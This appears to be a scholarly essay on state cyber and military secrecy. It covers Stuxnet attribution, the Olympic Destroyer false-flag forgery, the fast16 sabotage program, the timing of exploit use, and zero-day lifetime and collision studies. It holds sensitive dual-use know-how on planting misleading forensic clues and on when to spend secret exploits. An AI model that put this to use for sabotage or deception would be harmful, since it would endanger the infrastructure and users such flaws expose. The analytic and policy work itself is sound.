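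The human sources supplied information that the code could not, but some of what they said was wrong, or at least hard to reconcile with the other evidence. They told the newspaper that a version of the worm had disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after the worm's discovery in the summer of 2010. The institute dated the removal of about 1,000 centrifuges to several months before the discovery. The participants also blamed the worm's escape on a programming error, which one of them suspected the Israelis had introduced. The institute thought the escape was partly a result of the design, since the worm had to spread to reach its target. People who take part in an operation may know who ordered it but misremember the dates or prefer to blame others for mistakes.

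Stuxnet's secrets came out in the opposite order to the atomic bomb's. By the end of 2010, security companies had working copies and understood most of the method, but nobody outside the two governments behind it could yet say with much confidence whose it was.

### False clues at the Winter Olympics

An attacker who knows how investigators work can plant evidence to mislead them. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software took down the games' website and disrupted the wireless network. Some spectators could not print their tickets. Analysts named the software Olympic Destroyer and found that it resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups, which led to conflicting theories about who wrote it.

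The best clue to who made Olympic Destroyer pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools insert a small block of data, called the Rich header, into each program to record which tools built it. Researchers at Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one in software from Lazarus, a group that the American government links to North Korea. Few people pay attention to this header, so the match looked like strong evidence. But the researchers then found that the header listed an old version of Microsoft's tools while the rest of the program contained traces of a newer one, because somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus software.

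This more or less cleared Lazarus but did not identify the attacker. Later that month, anonymous American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. Private researchers came to suspect the same agency by tracing the servers and infected documents the attackers used beforehand. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred its national team over doping. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

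The forgery failed because the forger changed one technical detail but not the others that should have matched it. Investigators cannot always check for such mismatches. Working hours and scraps of language are easier to fake than a Rich header, and investigators have less to compare them with.

### A sabotage program from 2005

A more recent investigation found out much more about an operation's target than about its author. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The files included a list that helped NSA operators recognise other software on the machines they entered. In WHYY's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne recalled the odd instruction beside the name "fast16": "Nothing to see here, carry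 on."

Somebody uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, in October 2016 according to The Hacker News (2026), or a year later according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Guerrero-Saade found it there in 2019 but could not work out what it did. He and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually used AI to help decipher it and published their findings in April 2026. Timestamps dated the malware to summer 2005. It altered the results of high-precision calculations, and the two researchers proposed three engineering programs as its likely targets.

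The following month, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, and added another, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate crashes and explosions. Fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only after the simulated material's density exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only when an implosion bomb compresses it. Fast16 then falsified the pressure readings, so engineers may have concluded that a working design had failed. It recognised up to ten versions of the software, which suggests its makers had followed their victims' updates for years.

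Symantec published these technical details without naming an author. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that the evidence pointed to Iran's weapons programme as the target, though he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Zero Day judged that the United States, Israel or another ally had probably made the program. The published evidence for this is thin. The leaked list shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and did not want its operators to worry about it, which would make sense if the agency or an ally had written it. But a list of software to recognise would naturally include other countries' tools as well.

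The motive for publishing can also be disputed. The Chinese security company Antiy responded with *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which presents the exposure as a display of strength. That is possible, but a firm's motive for publishing does not change what the program did, and other analysts can examine the file themselves.

### Knowing and keeping quiet

A government that has identified who is responsible for an operation still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Edwards and Axelrod (2017) modelled this as a game in which a victim's best choice depends on what it knows, how vulnerable the attacker is and what each side believes about the other. Under some conditions, the victim does best to tolerate the attack.

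In his historical account *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that governments on opposite sides sometimes help hide each other's covert interventions because both fear a larger war. Once an intervention is public, leaders face demands to respond, and the intervening government cannot easily back down. As long as neither side mentions it, both have more room to hold back. Hiding an intervention can also reassure the opponent, since a government that hides its role presumably wants to keep the war limited.

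In his Korean War case, both sides kept the Soviet role secret. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew jet fighters against American aircraft over North Korea. Their planes had Chinese or North Korean markings, and Soviet commanders kept them away from the front line and the sea, where a downed pilot might be captured. American intelligence was not fooled, because it heard Russian on the radio. By 1952, American analysts were describing the situation as an air war between the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union. Washington kept this from the public. Paul Nitze, then a senior State Department official, later explained that Americans would have expected their government to respond, and the government did not want a wider war.

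The United States also had an ordinary intelligence reason for silence, because announcing that the pilots spoke Russian would have revealed to Moscow that someone was listening to them. Nitze's explanation supports Carson's, although Nitze gave it long afterwards. The two motives are compatible, and officials may not have needed to decide which mattered more.

Allison Carnegie and Carson examine the intelligence motive in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government may know that another state is breaking an international rule and want it punished, but publishing the evidence could expose an informant or a listening post and make it useless, and other states may not believe an accusation made without evidence. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international agency can ease this dilemma if it can receive intelligence and keep it secret, because it can then check the claim and report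 its own findings. After the American tip about Natanz in 2002, for example, the IAEA could report what its own inspectors found there without mentioning any spy.

Hacking has no comparable inspectorate, so governments often compromise by hinting at who was responsible. In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a virus that had disabled computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's ambitions in cyberspace. Rid and Buchanan point out that the press took this as an accusation, although Panetta had not explicitly linked the two. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers named the victims and described what the hackers had taken, but gave less forensic detail than a private company's report on the same unit fifteen months earlier.

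### Open secrets

Sometimes the public knows who sponsored an operation, though the sponsor admits nothing. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey Is the New Black* (2018) that scholars have paid too much attention to whether a denial is plausible. Many covert operations were open secrets at the time. A government may want people to guess that it was responsible, since this can frighten an opponent while leaving enough doubt to complicate a response.

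The CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan left wreckage and bodies, and newspapers reported them for years while American officials declined to confirm them. Shortly before leaving office, Bush urged Obama to preserve two classified programmes, the drones and the sabotage at Natanz. Only the sabotage was hidden from its victims. In Crimea in 2014, soldiers without insignia seized government buildings and military bases. President Vladimir Putin denied in March that they were Russian, then acknowledged Russian troops' role in April. Russia had annexed the peninsula by then, so the denial had not needed to convince many people or last very long.

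### Is deniability dead?

The common claim that deniability is dead because investigators have become so good at attribution is partly right. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much significant cyber activity has been attributed. Newspapers named Stuxnet's sponsors two years after its discovery, and investigators exposed the Olympic Destroyer forgery within a few weeks. A government that plans a large and damaging attack on a capable opponent should expect that opponent to work out who did it.

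However, these are only the operations that somebody noticed. When centrifuges began to fail at Natanz in 2008, American intercepts showed that the Iranians did not know why, and the attackers hoped they would blame bad parts or incompetence. Victims who think a machine has simply broken down do not look for an attacker. Stuxnet went undetected for about three years, fast16 stayed out of public view for more than twenty, and people may still be mistaking the effects of similar programs for engineering faults.

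Attribution also does not force anyone to confess. American intelligence knew that Soviet pilots were flying in Korea, but both governments still found it useful to keep the secret officially. The American government could refuse to acknowledge Stuxnet even after participants had described it to a newspaper. A sponsor can often still avoid an official admission, but it takes a larger risk than before if it needs the victim never to find out.

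## When do states choose to reveal or use a secret capability?

The governments behind Stuxnet had good reason to keep it secret while it was breaking centrifuges. But a capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, so governments sometimes reveal one deliberately. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, quotes President Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning one that the government does not acknowledge. Perimetr, a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, might have deterred an attacker who knew about it, but Moscow made the mistake of keeping it secret for some time.

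### Replacements and countermeasures

A government that reveals a clandestine capability may impress its rival, but it also gives the rival a reason to develop countermeasures. Most earlier scholars thought states therefore had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long disagree, at least about long rivalries in peacetime. In a war or a crisis, a government may need the military advantage at any moment, but a long rivalry gives it years to influence enemy leaders, allies and its own public. Holmes adds that people tend to side with whoever looks likely to win.

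Green and Long's theory has two variables. The first is how unique the capability is, meaning whether its holder could duplicate it or replace it with another that does the same job. A government with two ways of listening to an enemy's air force loses less by revealing one. The second is how well the adversary could respond, which depends on the cost of a countermeasure and on whether the adversary's bureaucracy would adopt it. Green and Long expect states to reveal a capability more often when they could duplicate it and when they doubt the adversary could counter it.

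Two episodes from the early 1980s show the extremes. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and the United States had nothing comparable to replace it, so it kept the programme secret. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released recordings of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique. Green and Long add that new procedures and encryption would have cost the Soviets a lot, and that their air defence forces were influential enough to resist an overhaul.

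The theory fits both episodes, but neither is a strong test of it. The evidence for CANOPY WING comes from a foreign intelligence service. Green and Long say only that their two variables may explain the release of the recordings, and an administration that wanted to embarrass Moscow might have released them regardless of those variables.

Most of the evidence in the journal article comes from the Cold War contest between submarines and the forces that hunted them. An earlier version of the work, Long (2016), focused on nuclear forces and also used this contest as its main example. The American decision to keep submarine tracking secret in the 1960s fits the theory well, because the Soviets could have countered it effectively with quieter submarines.

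The contest also changed over time. Early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that the submarines carrying them had to come fairly close to the American coast. Later missiles could reach the United States from much further away, and Soviet submarines increasingly stayed in "bastions", areas near home where aircraft and surface ships could protect them. Holmes attributes this partly to a long-standing Soviet preference for defence and partly to improvements in Western submarine hunting. Both governments therefore had to reconsider periodically what to hide, because a capability worth hiding in one decade might be worth showing in the next if its holder had found a replacement or the enemy had already adapted.

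Both variables mainly concern countering the capability. In *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long in the same journal, Allison and Herzog (2020) warned that disclosure also risks helping the technology spread. This is a serious problem for the theory because a rival with no defence against a weapon may still be able to build its own, and so may countries the disclosure was not aimed at. If the holder could easily duplicate a capability, others may also be able to build it easily once they know it works.

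A defender of the theory can reply that governments choose how much to disclose. The American announcement of the atomic bomb revealed much less than the design would have. Limiting disclosure helps only if the method is hard to work out from the announcement. An AI developer has to make the same judgment before announcing a model it is withholding. The theory should probably treat diffusion as a separate risk of disclosure, since neither of its two variables measures it.

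### Stealth aircraft, 1975 to 1988

The United States revealed its stealth aircraft gradually. Mahnken's chronology covers the F-117, a small attack aircraft, and the B-2, a long-range bomber.

| Date | What became public | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| June 1975 | *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was funding studies of an aircraft that could escape radar | How the aircraft would do it |
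| August 1980 | The defence secretary announced that the United States was developing stealth technology | The F-117, which was about two years from deployment |
| October 1981 | The Air Force named Northrop as the builder of a stealth bomber | The bomber's cost and design |
| June 1986 | The Air Force released the overall cost of the B-2 | What the B-2 looked like |
| 10 November 1988 | The Pentagon unveiled the F-117, five years after it became operational | Technical details of its stealth |
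| 22 November 1988 | Northrop's first B-2 went on public display | Technical details of its stealth |

The F-117 was in service for five years before the government admitted that it existed. To keep it secret, the Air Force built the aircraft a base in the Nevada desert for 200 million dollars. The B-2 bomber's official list of priorities put security ahead of performance, schedule and cost, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to its price.

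It also leaked. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer had sold the Soviets information about the B-2's radar, and in 1984 it arrested another engineer for trying to sell them B-2 secrets. Newspapers published drawings of the supposed stealth fighter, and in 1986 a toy company sold a model of it, the "F-19", which looked little like the real aircraft.

Secrecy can also make a weapon less useful to its owner. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that its soldiers had few chances to learn how to use it. The gun made little difference in the war against Prussia in 1870. The F-117's crews, by contrast, had several years to practise, although it was presumably harder to integrate a secret aircraft into other units' plans.

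American officials had unusually good information on how quickly the Soviets could respond to stealth. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A 1985 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. The Soviets knew about the American plans, but to respond they would have had to replace much of a huge and expensive radar network, and their development process was slow. Stealth was therefore a good candidate for disclosure under Green and Long's theory.

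However, the theory does not explain when the United States revealed its stealth aircraft. In August 1980, during a presidential election campaign, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that stealth technology "alters the military balance significantly". He spoke partly to answer criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 would also soon need a budget too large to hide easily. The announcement shocked the managers of the stealth programme. Reagan's officials had accused Carter's of playing politics with stealth, so they waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. Slow Soviet countermeasures made the risk of disclosure acceptable, but domestic politics seems to have influenced the timing more.

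In War on the Rocks, Mahnken lists the unveiling of the two aircraft among the cases in which the United States used disclosure successfully against the Soviet Union. One purpose of such a disclosure is to make a rival waste money, and he reports that the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 was deployed. But the Air Force deployed the F-117 secretly in 1983. If the Soviets were responding to it, they had learned about it from leaks, spies or Brown's announcement rather than from the ceremonies of 1988. The Soviet Union had also spent heavily on air defence since 1945, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

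Soviet spending to counter an earlier generation of American aircraft is a clearer case of waste. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, both very expensive, in response to American plans for very fast, high-flying aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft and instead flew its bombers low, where the Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping them.

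Governments also pretend to have capabilities they lack. In 1983 and 1984 the Pentagon ran four tests of an interceptor designed to hit a ballistic missile. Officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had worked, but the first three attempts missed by too much for the trick to be used. For the fourth test they dropped the explosion and illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it. The Pentagon later abandoned the deception, in part because the Soviets might have found out and become less impressed by American technology. If they had found out, the United States would also have had more trouble convincing them of a real capability without demonstrating it.

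### Disclosure during a crisis

Mahnken thinks that a new weapon unveiled during a crisis is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict, and that disclosure works better in peacetime. Jensen and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They built a mathematical model of bargaining between an aggressor and a defender, each unsure of the other's strength. In such models, states sometimes fight because one of them overestimates its chances, and revealing a weapon can correct that estimate before fighting starts.

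The model implies that a state should reveal a capability in three kinds of crisis. In the first, the state is much stronger than its rival realises, so disclosure can substitute for a direct show of force, but only if the rival notices the new weapon and understands what it means. In the second, the two sides are about equally strong, but the aggressor is gambling, perhaps because its leaders feel they are losing and have become willing to take risks. The defender reveals a weapon to make the gamble look worse. In the third, the state has performed badly in another war and wants to restore its reputation. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States would, because Russian forces had disappointed in Ukraine.

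These are conclusions about what a well-informed government should do. The study illustrates the first two with imagined confrontations over Taiwan and the South China Sea, which are not evidence that governments behave this way. Acting on the conclusions also requires intelligence services to make a difficult judgment about whether foreign leaders are confident or desperate. A government that misjudges this may provoke the escalation it wanted to prevent.

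In a crisis, it is also harder for a government to convince a rival that it has a secret capability. A government about to lose a confrontation has an obvious reason to bluff, and its rival knows this. The government can prove its claim by demonstrating the capability, but a demonstration usually gives away more than a statement.

How much this matters depends on how long a countermeasure takes. If a crisis lasts two weeks and the rival would need ten years to rebuild its radars, the holder loses nothing during the crisis by demonstrating the capability. But the rival might repair a software flaw before the crisis ends. Stealth aircraft are therefore much better suited than hacking tools to the kind of signalling the study recommends.

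### The best time to use a capability

Using a capability can reveal it too. In 1986 the Air Force nearly sent the F-117 to bomb Libya, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal that it existed. The aircraft first flew in combat in Panama in 1989, after its unveiling. In 1999 Serbian forces shot one down and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia. In 2011 a secret stealth helicopter carrying American commandos crashed at Osama bin Laden's house, and the crash revealed that the model existed.

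A state that uses a secret capability risks losing it, so it has to decide whether today's target is important enough to justify that risk. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) gave a formula for this decision in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They wrote about ways of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers, but the same reasoning applies to other capabilities that can be lost once they are used.

In their model, the owner learns each year what it would gain by using the capability that year. This is the stake, *s*. The owner does not know what later stakes will be, only how likely each value is. It chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the capability whenever the stake is at least *T*. Three numbers describe what happens afterwards:

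- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the capability will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does not use it.
- The discount factor, *w*, is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. Axelrod and Iliev take 0.9 as typical.

Let *G* be the average stake in the years when the stake reaches the threshold, or E(*s* given *s* ≥ *T*). The value of the capability to its owner, *V*, is then:

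V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first half covers years when the owner uses the capability. It gets the gain and keeps whatever the capability is still worth, reduced by the risk that its use gave the capability away. The second half covers years when the owner waits. It gains nothing that year, and may still lose the capability because the target happens to repair the weakness. *V* appears on both sides because a surviving capability presents its owner with the same choice next year. Solving for it gives:

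V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G ÷ (1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S))

Suppose that each year's stake is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Let *w* be 0.9 and *S* be 0.3, so that the capability has a 30 per cent chance of surviving each use. The table gives the capability's value at each threshold, both for one that would often disappear even if unused (*P* = 0.4) and for a durable one (*P* = 0.95).

| Use it when the stake is at least | Value if P = 0.4 | Value if P = 0.95 |
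|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4.79** | 4.79 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 5.27 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 5.61 |
| 4 | 3.65 | **5.71** |
| 5 | 2.74 | 5.39 |
| 6 | 1.53 | 4.12 |

For example, with a threshold of 4 the owner uses the capability in half of all years, for an average gain of 5, so the numerator is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If *P* is 0.95, the denominator is 0.4375 and the fraction equals about 5.71.

The owner of the fragile capability should use it at once, whatever the stake. Waiting for a stake of 4 would lose about a quarter of the capability's value, because somebody would probably repair the weakness first. The owner of the durable capability should ignore stakes of 1, 2 and 3. The two columns agree in the first row because how long the capability would last unused doesn't matter to an owner who uses it every year.

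Using the capability today reduces its chance of surviving until next year from *P* to *S*, so its owner loses w(P − S)V in future value. This loss is about 0.43 for the fragile capability, which is less than the smallest stake. It is about 3.34 for the durable one, so using it is worthwhile for a stake of 4 but not for a stake of 3.

Persistence and stealth both make a capability more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing. The owner of a more persistent capability can wait for a better occasion, while the owner of a stealthier one has less reason to save it because it will probably survive being used. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, persistence stays at 0.8 while stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and the best threshold for using the capability falls from 3 to 1.

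How long a state should wait also depends on how much the stakes vary. Criminals who steal credit card numbers can expect roughly the same gain every time, so they should use a capability as soon as possible and for as long as possible. In international politics, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the owner of the durable capability should wait for a 16 or a 32. So a country that has seen only minor attacks in quiet years cannot conclude that its enemies have nothing better.

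When more people search for software flaws, they are more likely to find one that somebody else is hiding, which lowers that flaw's persistence. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, this gives owners less reason to wait, so Axelrod and Iliev expect them to use their flaws sooner and at lower stakes. The size of this effect depends on how often different people find the same flaws, which researchers have tried to measure directly.

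### Four decisions, judged afterwards

Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with four real decisions. They judged that Stuxnet, which depended on four separate unknown flaws, had low persistence but good stealth, and that its makers saw the stakes as very high. All three factors favoured early use. Iran's 2012 attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company reached 30,000 computers but was not at all stealthy, and the company finished its clean-up within four days. Under the model, such an attack can still make sense if Iranian leaders badly wanted to show that they were not passive. Chinese military hackers kept spying on ordinary targets when the stakes were ordinary, perhaps because they expected their methods to become obsolete soon, or because some of their victims took years to notice.

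The fourth case concerned trade rather than computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, stopped exporting them. Electronics manufacturers need these materials, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China to prevent it from doing this again. China's control of the market might have lasted for many years if China had not used it, and China could hardly have used it unnoticed. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China should have waited until more was at stake.

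This case is the most informative because it is the only one in which the government's action did not match the model. In the others, outsiders had to guess the stakes and the survival chances after the event. If Iran attacks with a poor weapon and the explanation is that the stakes must have seemed high, the model seems able to fit anything Iran could have done. The formula is more useful to an owner, who can estimate the stakes and survival chances before deciding, than to a historian trying to reconstruct them.

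### Deterrence, theft and a thinking opponent

The formula assigns no value to a capability that is never used, but a weapon may prevent a war without being used. Green and Long's question cannot be addressed this way, because the owner in the model can use the capability or wait, but cannot announce it.

A simple extension of the example gives a rough estimate of how much value an owner would lose by announcing a capability. If announcing the durable capability prompts the target to search harder for weaknesses, and persistence falls permanently from 0.95 to 0.4, the capability's value falls from 5.71 to 4.79. The announcement is then worth making if its political benefit is more than about 0.92, which is less than the lowest stake in the game. The loss is small because the owner can respond by using the capability immediately instead of saving it. It would be larger if a warned target also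 noticed attacks sooner, since stealth would fall too.

Theft does not fit the formula either. Persistence covers the chance that a capability stops working, but a stolen capability usually still works. The thief may use it against the owner or publish it, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's tools. The longer the owner waits, the more likely this becomes, so an owner who worries about theft should set a lower threshold than the formula gives. The owner might even do better to tell the software's maker about the flaw.

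In the model, the target also never considers the owner's choice. The stakes vary at random, and the capability's chances of survival don't depend on them. A real opponent can work out that its enemies are saving their best tools for a major confrontation, and can inspect its networks more carefully as tension rises. The capability would then be least likely to work just when its owner had planned to use it. The owner can anticipate this and strike earlier, while the stakes are moderate.

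If both sides hold such capabilities, each also has to worry that the other will strike first. Axelrod and Iliev left this two-sided game to future research. They also assumed that the owner can't predict next year's stakes from this year's, and acknowledged that this is less plausible over very short periods. In a crisis, both governments can see the stakes rising and can predict tomorrow's fairly well from today's.

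## How long do offensive secrets last?

Axelrod and Iliev's formula is useful only to an owner who can estimate how long a secret capability will last unused. There is little data on this for most weapons, but people find thousands of software vulnerabilities and often record the dates.

### One group's private stock

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied 207 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits came from a private group of researchers, given the pseudonym BUSBY to protect its anonymity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated its stock as a rough guide to what a capable state might hold.

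For each exploit, three analysts looked for the date when BUSBY found the vulnerability and judged it worth exploiting, and the date when an outsider made it public, if anyone had. They spent 30 to 45 minutes per vulnerability searching databases, mailing lists and other public sources. The analysts also counted a vulnerability as public if somebody had publicly described it as an ordinary error without realising it was a security problem.

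The average zero-day exploit in the RAND study lasted 6.9 years before outsiders disclosed the vulnerability it used. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Neither the type of vulnerability nor the type of software reliably predicted which exploits would last, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average.

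These figures come from an incomplete record of one group's exploits. BUSBY's data left out another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share, and only 61 per cent of the rest had all the dates the calculations needed. The analysts did not have permission to run most of the exploits to check whether they still worked. More than half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to project how long those would last.

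The simplest projection assumes that a vulnerability faces the same risk of disclosure every year. If the mean life is 6.9 years, the share that survives for *t* years is then:

Share surviving = e^(−t/6.9)

A constant-risk model predicts that a quarter of the vulnerabilities will no longer be secret after 2.0 years and three quarters after 9.6, close to the 1.5 and 9.5 years in the study. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Ablon and Bogart used a constant-risk model to estimate the mean lifetime. The main difference is in the early years, when outsiders disclosed vulnerabilities somewhat faster than the model predicts.

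If the risk of losing it is constant, an unused exploit with this mean life has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving another year. In the earlier example with stakes from 1 to 6, its owner should use it for any stake of 3 or more. A bought exploit with a mean life of 1.4 years has only about a 49 per cent chance of surviving another year, so its owner should use it immediately.

### Lifetime and collision rate

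The collision rate is the share of secretly held vulnerabilities that someone else finds independently in a given period. Ablon and Bogart put it at 5.76 per cent for a typical year. If this rate held steady, about 75 per cent of a stock would escape rediscovery for five years. But a mean life of 6.9 years implies that 13.5 per cent of the stock is lost each year, which would leave only 48 per cent after five years.

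Ablon and Bogart calculated both figures from the same dates, so most of the difference must come from how they summarised those dates. They calculated the share of the stock that outsiders had disclosed in each one-year interval and reported the median. The standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median, so outsiders must have disclosed a much larger share in some years than in a typical one. A few such years shorten the average life of a vulnerability but barely move the median. The same thing happens with shorter intervals, where the median for 90 days was 0.87 per cent, which adds up to only about 3.5 per cent over a year.

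The two measures also have different uses. An owner can use the lifetime to estimate how long an exploit will keep working, and the collision rate to estimate how likely a rival is to have the same exploit. A vulnerability can be eliminated without a collision, for example when programmers rewrite code for other reasons and unknowingly remove the flaw. A rival can also find a vulnerability and keep it secret, so that it continues to work for both the rival and the owner.

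RAND's data could not show how many of BUSBY's vulnerabilities a rival also knew about. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's stock with a rival's but could not get one, so they used public disclosures instead, which they admitted were a weak substitute. The rate at which foreign agencies found BUSBY's vulnerabilities could have been well above the 5.76 per cent a year measured from public disclosures.

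### Duplicate reports

In 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that millions of websites used. Nobody reported it for about three years, until a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. To measure how common such coincidences are, Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how many of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software makers had a second, independent report (*Taking Stock*, 2017).

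Overall, 12.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities were duplicates. The share was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox, and 21.9 per cent for Google's Android phone software. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 vulnerabilities. Earlier researchers had estimated between 1 and 9 per cent, mostly in studies of something else.

The first version of the paper contained two mistakes, which Herr and Schneier (2017) explained within days in *What You See Is What You Get*. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but some of these marked repeat reports by the same person or by Google's own automated testing system. The revised version counted a duplicate only if two different parties had found the flaw, which lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. They had also applied their rates to the NSA's secret stock without any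 evidence of what it contained.

Much of the gap between this study and RAND's comes from what each one counted. Herr and colleagues studied vulnerabilities that somebody had already reported, in popular products whose makers pay for reports, which meant many people were searching the same code. They counted a second report even if it came from the software maker's own staff. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws to exploit and keep secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws than bug hunters do and use different techniques. Bug hunters often rely on fuzzing, feeding a program junk data until it crashes, which tends to find different flaws than an expert finds by reading the code.

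The two studies also measured different periods. RAND's analysts could follow a vulnerability for years, but Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the public fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. This is probably one reason more than 60 per cent of the Chrome and Android duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. The rates would presumably have been higher if people had kept searching for the same unfixed flaws for a full year.

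For a government's secret stock, RAND's estimate is probably the more accurate of the two, since its data came from people who did similar work. However, one small piece of direct evidence supports the other estimate. Herr and colleagues note that when the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, one of five serious vulnerabilities among them had already turned up in somebody else's attacks. That is 20 per cent, but five are too few to give a reliable rate, and nobody outside the agency knows whether they were typical of its stock.

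### Keeping or reporting a flaw

A government that finds a vulnerability in widely used software can keep it secret for spying or report it to the maker. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own citizens and agencies continue to run software that a foreign government or criminal could attack in the same way. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh the flaw's value for spying against the risk to those users.

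In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published a list of questions, reproduced by Ablon and Bogart, for deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret. Some concern the damage an enemy could do with the vulnerability, and how much the economy and critical infrastructure depend on the software. Others concern how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. Another is how likely someone else is to discover the vulnerability, which the collision rate helps estimate. The expected harm from keeping a flaw secret is roughly the chance that an enemy finds and uses it, multiplied by the damage this would do.

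The estimates give very different results for a stock of 100 vulnerabilities. The table applies each rate every year, which is a simplification for the figures from Herr and colleagues.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Rediscovered in the first year | Still not rediscovered after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 6 | 75 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 11 | 56 |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 13 | 51 |
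| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 22 | 29 |

Herr told CyberScoop that if the collision rate was as high as his team had found, the government should keep fewer vulnerabilities or more strictly examine its reasons for keeping them. Ablon and Bogart saw arguments for both keeping and reporting a flaw. A low collision rate may mean that the software contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case reporting one would make users only slightly safer. Or it may mean that flaws are very hard to find, so an enemy is unlikely to find this one. Either explanation favours keeping the flaw secret. But even a 6 per cent chance that someone else will find it may be too high if it would let an enemy shut down something important.

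I find this last point hard to answer with an average.

 The collision rates say nothing about how much harm a particular flaw could do, and officials have to judge that case by case.

Daniel also asked whether the government could use a vulnerability for a short time and then report it. RAND's 90-day figure of under 1 per cent makes this look fairly safe, but the early cluster of duplicates in Chrome and Android suggests that some flaws are most at risk in their first weeks. According to slides that Herr, Ablon and colleagues prepared for the Black Hat security conference, the process had disclosed more than 91 per cent of vulnerabilities since 2014, but the few the government kept may have been the most powerful.

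### AI bug-finding

All of these rates date from before AI systems could find serious vulnerabilities by themselves. If many people run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and secret vulnerabilities should then become public sooner.

Software maintainers reported this kind of duplication in 2026. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat wrote in April that several independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the period when the finder and the software's maker keep it private. Lang (2026) gave no figures.

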